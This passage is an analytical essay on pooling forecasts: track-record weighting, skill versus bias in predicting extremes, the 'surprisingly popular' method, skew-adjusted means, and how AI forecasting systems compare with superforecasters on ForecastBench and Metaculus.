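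Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on those 38 questions would therefore probably have made little difference to the group's long-run forecasts. If the comparison included all 169 participants, a correlation of about 0.15 would have been statistically significant, so a strong link between accuracy and long-run forecasts should have shown up. A weaker link could have been missed, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If half the variation in accuracy scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, just below that threshold.

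Forecasters with good short-run records held the same range of views on long-run risk as everyone else. This doesn't mean that they were wrong about that risk, or that their skill is useless for forecasting it. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether accuracy over five to eight years is associated with any particular view.

### People who have called an extreme correctly

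Correctly predicting a surprise may be a poor reason to give a forecaster more weight. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) studied economists in a regular Wall Street Journal survey. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average forecast. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall, and the one with the most correct extreme predictions had the worst record of all. Two laboratory experiments also fitted this pattern. In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) found that the most accurate economists overall were those who stayed close to conventional wisdom.

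NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains this by noting that people who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions. A small model shows how strong the effect can be. In it, outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and each forecaster sees a signal equal to the outcome plus an independent error with the same variance. The best forecast is half the signal, because on average the other half is error. A careful forecaster gives that forecast, while an overreactor gives the signal itself. An outcome or forecast is extreme if it is above 2.

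| | Careful forecaster | Overreactor |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Extreme outcomes predicted | 6% | 64% |
| Extreme predictions that come true | 61% | 18% |

The overreactor correctly predicts ten times as many extreme outcomes but has twice the average error. If one forecaster in ten is an overreactor, someone who has just predicted an extreme outcome correctly has a 53% chance of being one. The last row is a better guide to skill, but calculating it requires all of a person's extreme predictions, including the forgotten ones.

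Denrell and Fang's economic data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005, a limitation the blog Daily Speculations criticizes, and the US had no recession in that period. The economists also predicted single values rather than giving probabilities, so the results may not apply to someone who gives an extreme outcome a 15% chance when most people give it 2%. That person may be doing what a careful forecaster should.

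### Skill or a fixed lean towards speed

Todd judges that AI company leaders made the most accurate forecasts, though they expected slightly faster progress than occurred. They may have had better information, since they see models before release and decide how much to spend on the next ones. But a forecaster who always expects rapid progress would also look accurate after 18 months of rapid progress.

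Other forecasts of fast progress have been less accurate. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by August 2026. Four had missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. These aren't a fair sample, because the site picks the most prominent predictions. The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was happening at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to 75%. At those rates, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 to 18 months.

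One way to test forecasters' skill is to check whether they can tell which milestones will arrive on time. Suppose seven out of ten do. A forecaster who gave all ten a 70% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.21, and one who gave them all 30% gets 0.37. If only three had arrived on time, the two scores would have been reversed, so the gap between them reflects only the overall pace of progress. A third forecaster, who gave 85% to the seven that arrived on time and 35% to the other three, also averages 70% but scores 0.05.

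An analyst can apply this to a real record by replacing all of a person's forecasts with their average and scoring them again. The first forecaster's score doesn't change, while the third's rises from 0.05 to 0.21. The change in score measures how well the person distinguishes between milestones, whatever their lean. This method requires a complete list of probabilities, but company leaders mostly make occasional public remarks.

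Judging the overall pace is also a skill, but testing it requires a record that covers both slow and fast periods. It would help to know whether a person lowered their forecasts before a slowdown, or was equally optimistic about technologies that disappointed. One could also compare company leaders' forecasts about their own company with their forecasts about its rivals. If only the forecasts about their own company are accurate, the leaders probably have private information, which justifies giving their forecasts extra weight on questions about that company but not on others.

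A forecast with a consistent bias can still be useful, because an organizer can correct for it. If a leader's predictions usually take twice as long as stated to come true, the organizer can double the stated time and still use the rest of the forecast. But that correction would be based on the same 18 months, and forecasters disagree about whether those months are typical. In November 2026, Scott Alexander reported on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that forecasting experts were divided. Some see the repeated underestimates of AI as one large correlated error, after which the usual methods should work again. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates works badly for AI, and that reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws (the regular improvement of AI with more computing power and data) works better. If the first group is right, giving more weight now to forecasters who expect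 fast progress would be a mistake.

### Finding an informed minority

A few people on a panel may know something the others don't, even if nobody has a track record. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) try to find them by asking each person for their own answer and the share of others who will agree. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more common than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who correctly say no also expect most others to say yes, so "no" is more common than the group predicted.

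Suppose a panel votes on whether an AI will pass a test. Everyone starts out believing there is a 30% chance that it will. They all know that 40% of the panel will see evidence that persuades them to vote yes if the AI is going to pass, and 10% will if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, someone who has seen persuasive evidence puts the chance of passing at 63% and expects 29% of the panel to vote yes. Someone who hasn't puts the chance at 22% and expects 17% to vote yes.

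| | Yes votes | Average prediction of yes votes | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is going to pass | 40% | 22% | yes |
| The AI isn't going to pass | 10% | 18% | no |

The majority votes no in both cases, but the method gives the right answer in both. It works because nobody is certain which case they are in, so the average prediction always falls between 10% and 40%.

On questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. All of those questions already had answers that somebody could know. For a future event, the method can at best recover the answer that the panel's evidence supports. It also picks an answer instead of giving a probability.

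The "surprisingly popular" method can also fail if people misjudge how common a view is. Suppose 20% of a panel are enthusiasts who would vote yes whatever the evidence, and they expect 30% of the panel to agree with them. The other 80% have barely heard of this group and expect 5% to vote yes. The average prediction is 10%, below the actual 20%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular even though nobody has any special information. AI researchers may well misjudge each other, since few of those in the AI Impacts survey realized how much they disagreed.

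Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2022), in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, look for the minority in the forecasts, so forecasters don't have to predict other people's answers. If most forecasts are low and a few are much higher, the distribution is skewed upwards, and their rule moves the average towards the few before extremizing it. They report that it beat other rules on a large set of geopolitical and general-knowledge questions.

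A simplified version, with settings chosen only for illustration, adds the gap between the mean and the median to the mean. The five forecasters who gave 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40% have a mean of 13.6% and a median of 5%, so the adjusted mean is 22.2%. Extremizing away from 50% with a power of 1.5 lowers it to 13.2%. Without the adjustment for skew, the result would have been 5.9%.

This approach has a particular problem with unlikely events because forecasts near 0% have much more room to rise than to fall. They are therefore often skewed upwards even if no forecaster has special information. If the true chance is 2% and five people say 1%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 10%, the mean is 3% and the adjusted mean is 5%. The skew also depends on whether the forecasts are expressed as probabilities or log odds. Making the same adjustment to the five original forecasters' log odds raises the pooled forecast only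 from 6.6% to 8.8%.

### How good AI forecasters have become

A forecasting pool could now plausibly include AI systems. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests them on questions whose answers are not yet known. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction platforms. In the first round, in 2024, superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best AI.

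By July 2026 the gap had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall and ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms. The institute calls this parity because the margins of error overlap too much to show that AI is better.

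Metaculus runs a more direct comparison. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gap had been about 20 points a year earlier. However, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

The AI victory in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup is weaker evidence. The Hindustan Times notes that the cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best and that its questions cover only four months. The winning bot took its developer less than 150 hours to build, and it beat systems from four startups that had together raised over $15 million. In the blog Telling the Future, the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with one of those startups, likens such results to exhibition matches, but thinks AI is now almost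 as good as skilled human forecasters.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts on ForecastBench all date from July 2024, so the institute has to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams have done better in experiments. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many AI systems enter every two weeks, so one of them will eventually score well by chance.

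A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* raised the opposite objection. The benchmark compares each AI system with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than the forecasts of individual members. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would update the human forecasts but might not have the forecasters work in teams.

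Of Good Judgment's objections, the most important for pooling is that some AI systems may be copying market prices. For questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, and Cassi AI's system came closest to beating the market.

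Dominus also looked at how AI models forecast without a market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the price, though they lack the tools of the best entries. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. An AI forecast that mostly repeats the market price adds almost nothing to a pool that already includes it, and it may be much less accurate on a question that nobody is trading.

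### Why a hundred runs are not a hundred forecasters

Running an AI model a hundred times can cost less than hiring one superforecaster. But the runs share so much of their training and news that their errors might have a correlation of 0.9. In that case, averaging any number of runs would remove at most 10% of a single run's mean squared error.

Extra runs can also reduce the influence of better information. An invented example illustrates the effect of weighting. A pool contains ten people and 90 runs of one AI model, all equally accurate individually. The correlation between errors is 0.5 for any two people, 0.9 for any two runs, and 0.4 for a person and a run.

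| Pool | Squared error, compared with one forecaster |
|---|---|
| The ten people | 55% |
| The 90 AI runs | 90% |
| All 100, equal weights | 81% |
| Half weight on the people, half on the AI runs | 56% |
| Three-quarters on the people, one-quarter on the AI runs | 52% |

Counting every run as a separate forecaster makes the pool much worse than the ten people alone. Giving all the runs together a quarter of the weight makes it slightly better, because the runs and the people make partly different mistakes. Systems that use different models, data and search methods should improve the pool more than repeated runs of one model, if they are accurate. Wilson reports that a pool of all 274 bots in the Metaculus comparison scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, far worse than the pool of the ten best bots.

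### AI forecasts of AI progress

There seems to be no published test that compares AI systems with people on a substantial set of questions about AI progress. ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup cover a wide range of subjects, so a system could do well on both and still make the same errors as people when forecasting AI progress.

Alexander describes the closest thing to a test, which is a single question. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September. If both groups were wrong for the same reason, such as relying on the same history of slow progress in mathematics, adding AI systems to the pool would not have helped much.

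Alexander asked experts at the Forecasting Research Institute whether telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress would fix this. They said it doesn't work, because the AI raises all its AI-related forecasts without working out what fast progress would imply for each one. Its forecasts then lean toward fast progress regardless of the question, like those of a person who gives every milestone 70%.

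A proper test could use an existing benchmark, ForecastBench, which already sorts its questions by subject and draws some of them from Metaculus and Manifold. Both platforms host questions about AI. The institute could score the AI questions separately and show whether the systems do worse on them than on the others.
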